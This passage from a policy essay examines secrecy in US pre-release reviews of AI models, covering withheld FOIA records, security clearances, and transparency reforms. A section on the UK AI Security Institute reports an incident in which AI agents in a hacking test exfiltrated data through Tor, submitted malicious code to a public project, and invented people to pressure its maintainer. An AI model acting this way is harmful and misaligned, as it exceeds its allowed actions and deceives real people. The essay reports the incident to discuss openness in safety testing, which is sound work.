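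The two sides also reached an agreement that month, but the government still refused to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October ONCD sent a reply covering all four agencies, with a list of 30 records that it was withholding in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) gives the details:

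| Records withheld | Number | Pages | Dates in 2026 | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 1 | 7 | 31 July | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 1 | 7 | 24 May | 5 |
| Emails and one letter telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 28 | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | 1, 3 and 4 |
| Total | 30 | 60 | | |

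The list assigns page 22 to two records, so adding up the pages in each record gives 61 instead of 60. OSTP released the 132 pages from September separately, before the narrowed request.

The listed messages about trusted partners began five weeks before officials finished the framework and continued for more than six weeks afterwards, so the government was choosing who got early access before it had final rules for doing so. The only record the government cited on legal authority was a draft written before Trump signed the order. It listed no terms for companies that take part in GOLD EAGLE, so either it had given them no written terms or its search did not find any.

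#### Whether the exemptions fit

FOIA's Exemption 1 protects properly classified information. ONCD wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", but in August a White House official had described the framework as unclassified. The official may have been wrong or may have meant only part of it. Officials may also have classified it later. The Obama administration's order allows this even after a FOIA request, if senior officials are involved. If only some passages are classified, the agencies must normally release the rest, though they say they cannot separate any of it from the classified passages.

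Exemption 3 covers information that another law protects. The government cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, whose approaching expiry had made the lawsuit urgent. That act protects what companies tell the government about cyber threats and defences, so it seems a poor fit for rules that officials wrote.

Exemption 4 protects confidential business information. The government argues that it chose the trusted partners from confidential customer lists that AI companies submitted. This is a plausible reason to hide the names of customers who were not chosen, but a weaker reason to hide the government's own decisions about who received early access.

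Exemption 5 protects internal advice, legal advice and some communications with the president. It fits the draft order fairly well but the framework less well, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1975 that agencies cannot use the protection for internal deliberations to hide the "working law" they apply. The privilege for presidential communications is broader, but in 2013 a federal judge in Washington ordered the release of an unclassified directive on foreign aid that President Obama had distributed to agencies, and criticised the government for trying to govern by "secret law".

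Protect Democracy therefore has a good argument for getting at least part of the framework, though a judge who accepts that the framework is properly classified could reject the whole request. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by 6 November, and none appears to have followed by early December. Even if Protect Democracy eventually wins, the records will come too late to inform the decisions it wanted them for.

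### When officials may keep secrets for voters

A democracy can keep some things secret from its voters. They elect officials to make decisions for them, and some decisions work only in secret. A police force that published its patrol routes, for example, would help burglars more than residents. Voters might reasonably choose a government that can hide a code-breaking method from an enemy, and they can remove officials whose results disappoint them. VandeHei, who revealed much of the government's secret work on AI, still called its general approach "smart, proactive thinking".

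The political theorist Dennis Thompson argued in 1999 that government secrecy is legitimate only if the decision to keep the secret is open to public debate. For example, residents need to know that secret police patrols exist and who approves them, but not where the police will patrol tonight. Somebody outside the executive must also be able to see the secret and act on it, because voters cannot punish a mistake they never learn about. The secrecy should end when the reason for it does, so that voters can eventually judge the decision.

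These conditions are easier to meet for facts and operations than for rules, because people who cannot read a rule cannot tell whether an official followed it. The NSA's test questions could meet all of them if the intelligence committees can inspect the questions with expert help. The framework does not yet meet them. The public knew that reviews existed but learned only from a news report in December that officials had rejected models. Senators were still asking for the framework's text two months after officials finished it, and the government has announced no date for releasing it.

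## Cleared insiders and uncleared researchers

Almost everyone except elected officials and judges needs a clearance to inspect a secret AI test. Clearance rules therefore help determine which scientists work on AI risk inside the government and which can only comment from outside.

### Who cannot get a clearance

Every applicant needs a sponsor, so a scientist first has to find an agency or contractor that wants their help. A first Top Secret clearance also costs the agency at least $5,000, according to *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a 2025 report by the legal research institute LawAI. An official has little reason to spend that money on a scientist known mainly for criticising the programme.

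Only US citizens can hold a clearance. An agency can sometimes give a non-citizen with rare skills limited access to particular material, but not to anything Top Secret. Naturalized citizens are eligible, though adjudicators weigh their relatives, property and loyalties abroad. A researcher who phones her parents in Beijing every week may wait longer for a clearance than a colleague with no family abroad, and may not get one.

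These rules exclude more people in AI than in most fields. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. The citizenship rule must exclude a smaller share, because the 70% includes naturalised citizens and Americans who studied abroad. Another survey found that 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 took their first degree in China. The leading companies do not publish how many of their researchers are foreign citizens.

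Past drug use disqualifies some people from getting a clearance and discourages others from applying. Most states have legalised marijuana in some form, but federal adjudicators can still count it against an applicant. Experts told LawAI that some agencies tolerate almost no past use, while others overlook use from several years ago. Agencies can make exceptions for people they badly need, but they don't seem to follow a consistent standard. LawAI thinks this may put off many people in Silicon Valley. That is plausible, but it is based on interviews, and LawAI doesn't say how many experts the government has lost this way.

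### Waiting times

Officials publish waiting times on two different bases, one of which leaves out the slowest tenth of cases.

| Group | Cases counted | Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole executive branch, January to March 2026 | Fastest 90% | 148 days | 85 days |
| Target for the executive branch | Fastest 90% | 75 days | 40 days |
| Defense Department contractors, latest 2026 figures | All | 243 days | 197 days |

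The executive-branch figures come from the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), which projected almost no change for April to June. The trade site ClearanceJobs reported the contractor figures, which are probably a better guide for an AI company's staff. A contractor's Top Secret clearance takes an average of 97 days to investigate and another 126 to decide.

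GAO, the congressional watchdog, found that Top Secret clearance cases were taking longer from fiscal year 2022 to 2025. The government has since become faster, and in the last quarter of 2025 the fastest 90% of Top Secret cases took 205 days on average. But the backlog of investigations began growing again in 2026. All these numbers are approximate, since GAO found inaccurate or incomplete figures among the statistics that agencies reported for mid-2024.

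The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) estimates that about 80% of people going through vetting can begin work before the final decision, although only about half of agencies supplied data. These people may not have access to classified information when they start. Interim clearances can save several months, but LawAI heard that some agencies restrict them so heavily that they are of little use. Getting access to the most sensitive intelligence often takes a year or more.

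These delays are much longer than the 30 days officials get to review a new AI model. If a contractor sponsored an outside expert on the first day of a review, the average Top Secret decision would come about seven months after those 30 days ended. In practice, officials who need an outside opinion have to ask someone who is already cleared.

### The dispute over foreign staff

In 2026 some officials also wanted to restrict foreigners' access to unclassified models inside the companies. In March the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, complained in court papers about Anthropic's reliance on staff with ties to China, according to a Washington Post article quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026). Just Security reports that officials had also considered barring foreign employees from the most advanced models,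 but that companies objected and Executive Order 14409 did not include the ban.

The Commerce Department's June export controls on two Anthropic models briefly had much the same effect. They covered foreigners inside the United States, so Anthropic had to lock its own foreign employees out of the models.

The argument started again in October, when the FBI arrested a Saudi engineer at OpenAI over a recording device in a conference room. Prosecutors accused him of intercepting conversations or trying to, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). They did not charge him with espionage. Palmer Luckey, who runs the weapons company Anduril, and the investor Shaun Maguire responded that the industry should concentrate on hiring Americans. Katrina Mulligan, who works on national security at OpenAI, had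 taken the opposite view in April, calling foreign staff a "national strategic asset" and asking for a faster route to citizenship, which would also make more of them eligible for clearances.

Supporters of restrictions have reason to worry, because a foreign government can threaten an employee's family at home, and one person with access to a model's weights could do enormous damage. But a ban would push researchers towards rival countries, including China, which actively recruits them. It would also miss spies who target citizens.

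Just Security proposes that companies vet employees according to the harm each could do. Companies would check most employees only for immigration status and against government watchlists. People who test unreleased models for dangerous abilities would also answer questions about their foreign contacts, and the few who could copy the weights would face something close to a clearance investigation. Defence contractors have used similar plans for decades.

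Even this plan would keep some foreign researchers away from safety work. US arms-export policy is to refuse licences for Chinese citizens, so a company might have to exclude its Chinese staff from certain tests of AI models' weapons knowledge. In December, the NSA was reportedly considering a clearance requirement for AI researchers who work on cryptography, which would exclude nearly all non-citizens from that work.

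The vetting could also create new secrets. California law lets employees request a copy of certain background reports that an outside firm prepares for their employer, which makes it hard to investigate someone discreetly for foreign influence. NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of June 2026, offers AI companies government help with vetting. Just Security suggests that officials could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation. An engineer might then lose access because of information withheld from both them and their manager.

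### What a clearance does to its holder

Clearance holders sign a non-disclosure agreement that lasts for life. Many also accept prepublication review, which requires them to submit their writing on related subjects to the government before publishing it. This duty covers CIA and NSA employees and people with access to the most sensitive intelligence, and it usually lasts for life too. A safety researcher who spent six months at the NSA in 2026 might still have to submit an article about AI in 2046.

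The Supreme Court gave this system strong support in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA analyst, had published a critical book about the American evacuation of Saigon without submitting it for review. Although the government accepted, for the purposes of the case, that the book revealed no classified information, the court ruled six to three that Snepp had broken his agreement and let the government take all his profits from the book. The majority thought an agency with a wider view of its secrets could spot dangers an author would miss. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, warned that an agency could misuse the review to delay a critical book or persuade the author to soften it.

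Five former government employees later challenged the modern system as vague and slow. A federal appeals court rejected their case in 2021, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it the next year. Delay is especially harmful in AI, where a finding can become obsolete within a few months.

Cleared people also have to be careful about facts that everyone else can discuss, because leaked information stays classified. After WikiLeaks began publishing American diplomatic cables in 2010, the White House told federal employees not to read them without authorisation. Columbia University's school of international affairs passed on a warning to students that discussing the cables online could hurt their chances of a government job. For the same reason, an expert who has read a secret report on AI and bioweapons may avoid commenting on a public paper on the subject, in case a correction confirms something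 secret, and readers may take that silence for agreement.

Many people depend on their clearance for their living. A contractor who loses access may lose their job, and someone who has had no access for more than 24 months generally needs a new clearance. ClearanceJobs reports that an unresolved alert from the government's automated record checks can stop a person from moving to another project, with no reliable timetable for a resolution. Courts offer little help, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that nobody has a right to a clearance.

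Officials have sometimes used this dependence against people who disagreed with them. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime bomb laboratory, after a hearing that examined his opposition to a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb as well as his Communist associations. The Energy Department voided that decision in 2022. In April 2025 President Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA who had vouched for the security of the 2020 election. Trump also suspended the clearances of people at SentinelOne, the cybersecurity company where Krebs worked, and Krebs resigned a week later. The two cases show that people can lose their clearances for criticism and that their colleagues can be hurt too. Nobody seems to have measured how many ordinary clearance holders keep quiet for this reason.

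### How secrecy distorts judgement

Access to secrets can also change how people listen to others. Daniel Ellsberg, the analyst who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, warned Henry Kissinger about this in late 1968, when Kissinger was about to become President Nixon's national security adviser. Ellsberg recalled the conversation in his 2002 memoir, *Secrets*. He predicted that Kissinger would feel exhilarated by his new clearances, and then foolish for having written about foreign policy without the information they gave him. Within weeks he would start to think everyone without that information was a fool. Whenever an outside expert spoke, he would wonder, "What would this man be telling me if he knew what I know?" He would become unable to learn from such people, and it would take him years to notice how often secret reports were wrong.

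Ignoring an outsider can be reasonable. An official who has read an intercepted message from a foreign group trying to build a certain weapon should trust the message over an expert who says no such group exists. But Ellsberg argued that officials also come to ignore outsiders on subjects where the secret information makes no difference. For example, an intercepted message about a terrorist's plans does not help anyone judge whether a test of an AI model had a proper comparison group.

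Outsiders have the opposite problem, because they cannot tell whether an official who claims to know better really does. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30% chance that the government has strong secret evidence of a danger. Officials who have such evidence say so 90% of the time. How much the researcher should learn from the claim depends on how often officials without strong evidence say the same thing:

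- If they do so 5% of the time, the chance that the evidence is strong rises from 30% to 89%.
- If they do so 60% of the time, it rises only to 39%.

The numbers are invented, but outsiders rarely know the real ones because they seldom see the evidence afterwards. An official who sincerely overrates weak evidence misleads the public as much as one who knowingly exaggerates it.

#### The Iraq estimate

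In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies produced a classified estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons.

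Part of the nuclear case depended on aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. The CIA thought the tubes were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Centrifuge specialists at the Energy Department thought the tubes were more likely for artillery rockets, and the specialists were right. The classified estimate recorded this disagreement. A public version released the same month mentioned only that some specialists believed the tubes were for conventional weapons, so readers could not tell that they included the government's own centrifuge experts.

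People outside the American system had useful evidence too. In March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors were working in Iraq, reported no sign of a revived nuclear programme. Vice-President Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong.

Secrecy was only one cause of the mistake. Many outside experts and foreign governments also believed that Iraq had chemical or biological weapons, so publishing more would not necessarily have corrected that part of the estimate. Openness would more likely have helped with the tubes, because engineers could have checked their dimensions and alloy against known rockets.

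#### Evidence beyond anecdotes

Ellsberg's warning rests on his own memory, published more than 30 years later, after he had become a famous opponent of secrecy. It has a little experimental support. In *The Secrecy Heuristic* (2014), Mark Travers, Leaf Van Boven and Charles Judd found that people rated foreign policy information as better when they believed it had been secret. But their subjects were members of the public, and officials who handle secrets every day may become more sceptical.

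A forecasting tournament that US intelligence agencies began funding in 2011 offers a rough test of how much access to secrets improves predictions. The columnist David Ignatius reported in 2013 that the best volunteers, using public information, were about 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts who could see secret material. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin argued in 2022 that much of the gap came from how the organisers combined the forecasts. Even if they are right, the analysts' access gave them no obvious advantage on these questions, which were mostly about world events. Nobody appears to have run a similar comparison for forecasts about the dangers of AI models.

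### The case for working inside

Cleared staff sometimes see real threats that outsiders miss. From late 2021, American officials warned that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. Many outside experts and some European governments doubted the warnings, partly because American intelligence about Iraqi weapons had been wrong before the 2003 war. Russia invaded in February 2022. An AI researcher with a clearance might similarly learn that a foreign agency is already using a model for attacks that public papers describe as hypothetical.

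Insiders can also help agencies that have trouble using outside advice. An official who cannot describe the real problem to an uncleared expert has to ask a vague question and usually gets a vague answer. A cleared expert can read the evidence, point to a particular error and propose a test the agency can run.

Cleared insiders also bring technical knowledge to classified meetings that lack it. LawAI describes the government's AI teams as small and overstretched. An engineer present when the head of the NSA told Senator Warner about Mythos could have asked whether the model had broken into classified systems or only found weaknesses in them. The Iraq estimate also supports this argument, since the specialists who understood the tubes could object only because they had clearances.

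Their objection did not prevail, however, which shows that access does not guarantee influence. The benefits of working inside are also hard to measure, because successes may stay secret for decades while failures such as the Iraq estimate become famous. The argument for getting a clearance is strongest when an expert's knowledge is rare inside the government and the decision depends on secret facts. It is weak for research that anyone can do on a public model.

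### Clearances in AI policy careers

Horizon, a nonprofit that places technical experts in federal offices, advises applicants in *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* that many AI policy jobs don't require a security clearance. Some of the work at CAISI, the Energy Department and the Treasury is unclassified. The NSA and other intelligence agencies generally require a full clearance, often with a lie-detector test, and the process can take a year or more. When the Trump administration gave the NSA a leading role in model reviews, it therefore moved work away from an office that could use uncleared staff.

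In June Horizon launched a Rapid Response Fellowship to get experienced people into government quickly. Someone who already has a clearance can start in many more offices, which favours former officials and contractors over academics. Horizon notes that some agencies have only a few people working on AI, so one extra expert can make a large difference.

#### Preparing for a crisis

The delays matter most in an emergency, such as the theft of a model's weights. LawAI found that even the faster ways of hiring outside experts routinely take three to six months. It proposes a national reserve corps of AI experts who would keep their ordinary jobs, get their clearances in advance, train together and serve for short periods when needed. NSPM-11 directs the government's personnel office to create a similar corps, the AI National Security Strategic Reserve.

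A reserve would largely eliminate the wait, but non-citizens would still be ineligible. Many experts also own shares in AI companies, and the government would have to resolve these conflicts of interest beforehand. The reserve could also extend lifelong secrecy duties to many more university and company scientists, including some who are never called up. Officials could limit this burden by giving reservists no secrets until a crisis begins and by not imposing a broad duty of prepublication review.

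#### Former intelligence staff at the companies

The companies are hiring people with intelligence experience. Ma, using workforce data that Reuters compiled, reports that Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work between January and mid-November 2026, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI hired 22, up from nine. Most such jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000. Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, sits on OpenAI's board, and Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA.

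These hires should help the companies resist spies. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has warned investors about people applying for its jobs under false identities. Former officials can also explain to engineers how people in the agencies think, though they cannot reveal classified information.

Some of the new staff monitor their colleagues. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles, according to a Financial Times article that Constantin summarises. Monitoring that catches theft could also discourage employees from raising safety concerns with outside scientists. No public evidence shows whether it has.

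### A biosecurity researcher who doubts a secret finding

Suppose officials restrict an AI model and announce that a classified test found it could help a beginner grow a dangerous virus. A virologist at an American university doubts this, because the beginners she teaches fail because of clumsy laboratory technique, not a lack of instructions. She is a US citizen but has no clearance.

She can ask the agency how many people took part in the test and whether a comparison group worked with only a search engine. Officials may answer if those facts are unclassified, but they may refuse even to discuss how they ran the test. The model's developer may know little more than she does, or may have promised to keep the results confidential.

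She can also request the report under FOIA, though the agency can withhold whatever it has properly classified. Under the Obama administration's order on classification, she can instead ask for a "mandatory declassification review". She has to describe the document well enough for staff to find it, and the agency can take up to a year to decide. If it refuses, she can appeal to a panel drawn from several agencies, but by then the developer will probably have replaced the model.

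An uncleared researcher may have a friend who has read a classified report but cannot tell her what it contains. If he advises her to drop the subject, she cannot know whether he has seen convincing evidence or is worried about losing his clearance.

Her best option is to run her own experiment. She could give two groups of beginners the same task with a harmless virus, and let only one group use the public version of the model. She could normally publish the result, though her funder might have attached conditions, and she should leave out details that would help an attacker. If both groups did equally badly, the official finding would look weaker. The agency could reply that it had tested a version without safeguards, which she cannot obtain.

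The agency might then offer to sponsor her for a clearance as a consultant. She would wait about eight months, the current average for contractors, and would see the report only if her assigned work required it. If the report convinced her, she could tell her colleagues that she had changed her mind but not why. If she found a serious mistake, she could explain it to the agency but not publish an explanation that relied on the secret evidence. Her agreement might also require her to submit later papers on the subject to the agency whose finding she disputed. She would therefore be wise to publish her own experiment before accepting the clearance.

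## Ways to keep dangerous details secret and the rest public

The virologist could have settled many doubts by learning from the classified report how many beginners took part and whether a comparison group had only a search engine. Neither fact would help anyone grow a virus. Most reform proposals call for publishing facts like these and keeping secret only the details that help an attacker.

De Mooy organises her proposals around five questions that a developer, a customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer: what makes a model subject to review, how long a review can last, who gets early access, how a developer can contest a decision, and what the public will learn.

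### Public triggers and secret tests

De Mooy wants the government to publish which kinds of capability lead to a review, how strong the evidence must be, and how the NSA director decides. The tests would stay secret, as in export control. Before it finished training, a developer could then predict whether the government would review its model.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, would divide the information similarly. It accepts secrecy for details that could help someone carry out a cyberattack, but sees no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. It argues that evaluations are meant to give people a second opinion on a company's safety claims, and that nobody can rely on that opinion without knowing what the evaluator checked.

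A published trigger reveals little, since foreign governments can already guess which abilities worry American officials. It is more likely to fail by going out of date. The *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House of Representatives bill from July 2026, would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A Commerce Department official would review that threshold at least every two years and publish the conclusion, but could only raise the threshold, not lower it. If the computing needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, as it did from 2012 to 2023, then two years from now a developer could match one of today's covered models with an eighth of the computing. The bill might not cover the newer model, even though it would be just as capable.

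### Summaries and yearly statistics

De Mooy also wants the government to publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. If a review led to a restriction, officials would have to announce it promptly and explain its basis.

Intelligence agencies already publish statistics about secret work. Since 2015 US law has required yearly counts of certain surveillance orders, and it lets companies report the number of demands they receive in broad bands, such as 0 to 499. Bands would not work for AI reviews because there are too few reviews. If a table listed six reviews and one rejection, and five of the models were already on sale, a rival could probably work out who had built the sixth. Spies would also learn from the rejection that the company had something worth stealing. Officials could reduce this risk by announcing the rejection at once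 but withholding the developer's name until it releases or abandons the model.

The figures could also mislead, because officials who privately persuaded a developer to withdraw a model could record the withdrawal as the developer's own choice. To prevent this, the government would need to define each outcome in advance and count withdrawals separately.

Outsiders cannot tell from statistics whether a particular decision was sound, so they also need summaries of the evidence. GAO, for example, gave a House committee a classified briefing on ageing plutonium in nuclear weapons and has published an unclassified summary of it. A summary is useful only if it includes the numbers and disagreements that a critic would need. The public version of the 2002 Iraq estimate failed this test because it did not identify the experts who disagreed.

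### Written reasons and appeals

De Mooy would limit a review to five possible outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited release, a fixed delay to gather more evidence, or a restriction under a named law. The developer would get a written explanation with narrow redactions, and could appeal to a different government authority. If the review ran out of time, the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power to stop it.

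A US federal appeals court required something similar in a 2014 national security case. In 2012 President Obama had ordered Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese citizens, to give up its wind farm projects near a US Navy site in Oregon. The court ruled that Ralls had a right to see the unclassified evidence against it and to respond, but Ralls did not get the classified evidence. An AI developer might find it harder to win such a case, because Ralls was losing property under a binding order and the AI review is officially voluntary.

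An agency's written reasons can help a developer cheat if they describe the exact task that worried officials. The agency can mostly avoid this by describing the model's ability (for example, "broke into well-defended networks without help") and keeping the task secret.

The automatic release is riskier, because a dangerous model could go on sale if the agency is short of staff and doesn't finish testing it. Officials who feared this might impose a restriction on the last day just to gain time. But with no deadline, they could delay a model indefinitely and never have to defend a decision.

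De Mooy would also require officials who stop reporting on the reviews to notify an inspector general or Congress. Repeated failures would end the programme unless Congress renewed it. This would give officials a strong reason to report, but missing paperwork could also end useful safety tests.

### Independent assessors and trusted partners

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint as assessors federally funded research centres, which universities and nonprofits run for the government. Candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Federal agencies would still make the final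 decision, as they do when outside assessors check the security of cloud services under the FedRAMP programme.

The centres have secure buildings and cleared staff, so they could read the secret evidence. Their contracts limit outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers, but they do depend on the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* counts 42 such centres and says each must have a long-term relationship with the agency that supports it. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, and one of the federation's candidates, a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, works for the NSA. A centre that often contradicted the NSA might worry about its next contract.

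A different sponsor could reduce this conflict. NIST already supports a cybersecurity centre, run by the nonprofit MITRE, and could ask it to do the assessments. Any outside assessor would give spies another place to steal an unreleased model from, and would use up some of the 30 days. The public would also gain little if the assessor's report stayed secret.

Second, the federation proposes that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A regional hospital network or water company could then see whether it qualified for early access and complain if officials passed it over. The criteria would give hackers some idea of who might have the model, but they could guess anyway that power companies and large banks were on the list. The proposal would fail if the criteria were so vague that officials could still choose whomever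 they liked.

### Cleared scientists on the JASON model

JASON is a group of independent scientists, mostly academics, that has advised the US government since 1960. Its members have clearances, so they can study classified evidence, and they often write a public summary as well as a secret report. The group chooses its own members. In 2002 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, stopped funding JASON after it refused to admit people the agency had picked. Another Pentagon office took over the funding.

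A similar group for AI could read a complete evaluation and announce whether the evidence supported the official conclusion. This would give the public some reason to trust a secret test, and the group's members would have university jobs to return to if they displeased the government. But the group would need permission to publish. It would also be small and limited mostly to US citizens, and its members might share the same blind spots.

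NNSA, the nuclear weapons agency, showed in 2026 how easily officials can withhold such permission. The agency plans to spend tens of billions of dollars making new plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons, and has often justified this by citing the age of the existing ones. Congress asked JASON to study how fast the pits were ageing. JASON finished the study in March and wrote a summary with "Unclassified" in its title.

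The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposes the rush to make new pits, requested the summary under FOIA. NNSA redacted the whole text, as the group reported in *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026). The redacted copy of JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) is a title page followed by blank pages, and it cites the FOIA exemption for internal advice, not the one for classified information. A notice on the title page also limits distribution to NNSA and its contractors. Keeping secrets out of the summary was therefore not enough to make it public, although NNSA had allowed summaries of two earlier JASON studies to be published.

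NNSA released the text on 7 August, about three weeks after the Union of Concerned Scientists published the blank pages. *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* (Liang, 2026) reports that JASON found changes in the pits but none that "call into question present weapons performance". *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2026) treats this as support for the Union's position. But JASON also encouraged NNSA to keep developing its ability to make pits, in case ageing causes problems later. Both sides could find something useful in the summary, which was a good reason to release it. NNSA still withholds the full report.

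A public summary can also say too little. In 2019 JASON wrote a two-page assessment that urged the government to restart plutonium pit production "expeditiously". The Federation of American Scientists' *NNSA Moves to Expand Plutonium Pit Production* quotes a critic who complained that the assessment contained no data at all. But because it called for more research into how long the pits would last, the physicist Steve Fetter inferred that existing experiments had not answered the question.

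An AI review group would need stronger protection than JASON had. Congress could let the group publish its own unclassified summary after, say, 30 days. During that time, officials could object to particular passages but not to the whole document. Congress could also require the summary to include the main numbers and any dissent.

### Automatic dates for declassification

Officials could declassify AI evaluations automatically, and much sooner than the usual ten years. A test result might become public a year after the model's release, or as soon as anyone can download a model with the same ability. The details of a software flaw might become public once most users have installed the fix.

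Releasing the evidence early would let outsiders check whether officials had been right. If an agency had delayed a model because of a danger it kept secret, researchers could later examine the evidence and decide how much to trust the next warning. The main risk is that an old test may still work on new models, so officials should release the test results sooner than the questions.

Declassification deadlines fail when officials can easily extend them. An agency could renew every classification for another year, or miss the deadline because nobody had time to review the documents. Congress can also delay releases. In 1998 it required more checks before release, after worries that agencies were revealing nuclear secrets by declassifying old records in bulk. Automatic declassification dates do not apply to Restricted Data, so they would not make NNSA's tests of Claude on nuclear topics public.

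### How Britain publishes its tests

The UK AI Security Institute works inside a government department and tests some models before release, but publishes much more about its work than the NSA does. The institute, then called the AI Safety Institute (2024), said it keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent people from manipulating the tests. It aims to publish a "select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information. It does not certify models as safe or decide whether companies may release them.

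The institute can publish quickly. It released its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, and was the only government body outside the US with access to test it, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It also publishes a report on trends across many models.

In the summer of 2026 the institute had to report its own mistakes. On 28 July its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AI agents with real internet access had been trying to solve a hacking exercise, and one had submitted malicious code to a public software project. That agent then invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

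The AI Security Institute published its *Incident Report* (2026) a week later. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. The institute admitted that it had set up some tasks wrongly, so that they appeared to the agent to be impossible within the rules. It also had no live monitoring designed for the test, and had not reconsidered its internet policy quickly enough as models improved. It had told GitHub, which hosts the software project, and planned an outside review by METR.

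On 23 October the AI Security Institute published a second account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), and a full research paper, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked people even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, so other testers had reason to check their own records.

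Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) the same day. It counts nine runs out of 43 in which Mythos 5 broke the rules. This matches the institute's figures, since one of the ten runs the institute counted involved OpenAI's model. Readers could also compare the two explanations of why the model behaved this way.

The case is weaker evidence of openness than it appears, because the agent had contacted strangers on a public website and the institute could hardly have hidden that for long. But no outsider would have discovered the badly written tasks. The institute also chooses which results go into the "select portion" it publishes, so readers cannot tell how many unwelcome findings it leaves out. A yearly count of all its tests, including unpublished ones, would help.

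### Sharing results with allies

American officials can share classified test results with allied governments, usually under an agreement about how the other country will protect them. The NSA briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on the encryption weaknesses of 2026, for example. But the recipient normally needs American permission to pass the information on. A British official who read a secret US report about a dangerous model might be unable to warn Japan's AI institute or a hospital in Leeds. If the Americans had marked the report "NOFORN" (no foreign nationals), the official could not have read it.

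Unclassified work avoids most of these problems. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says that the British institute signed an agreement with its American counterpart and had begun joint testing with it by the end of its first year. When the two later published their assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, every other government could read it. Sharing a classified report with the similar institutes in Australia, Canada, France, India, Japan and Singapore might need a separate decision for each country.

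Strict secrecy can harm an ally, as the history of nuclear weapons shows. British scientists helped build the first atomic bombs, but the US secrecy law of 1946 cut Britain off from American weapons research. Britain had to repeat much of the work and tested its own bomb in 1952. The two countries did not resume full cooperation until they signed a special agreement in 1958. To give an ally an AI evaluation that contains Restricted Data, the US still needs such an agreement.

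Intelligence agencies have a partial solution called a tearline. The author writes the full report above a line on the page and a less sensitive version below it. Officials can share the lower version more widely. An AI evaluator could put the intelligence that supports a warning above the line, and the warning and advice on what to fix below it. This works only if the lower version is specific enough to act on. The NSA's December encryption advisory was public, but many engineers did not know which algorithms to replace first.

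### Disclosure laws and bills

No federal law generally requires AI companies to tell the public about dangerous behaviour they discover in testing, according to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, September 2026). Other laws apply if an incident exposes personal data or matters to a public company's investors.

Members of Congress have proposed several disclosure laws. By 4 December 2026 none had passed.

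| Bill | What it would require | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Transparency, outside audits and security testing | Discussion draft released on 4 June; its sponsors introduced one part as the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act | Published safety frameworks and yearly outside audits | Introduced on 23 July and sent to House committees; since revised |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Reports to the Commerce Department on serious incidents | Introduced in the House on 25 June |
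| MONITOR Act | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | Announced by Senator Adam Schiff by early December |
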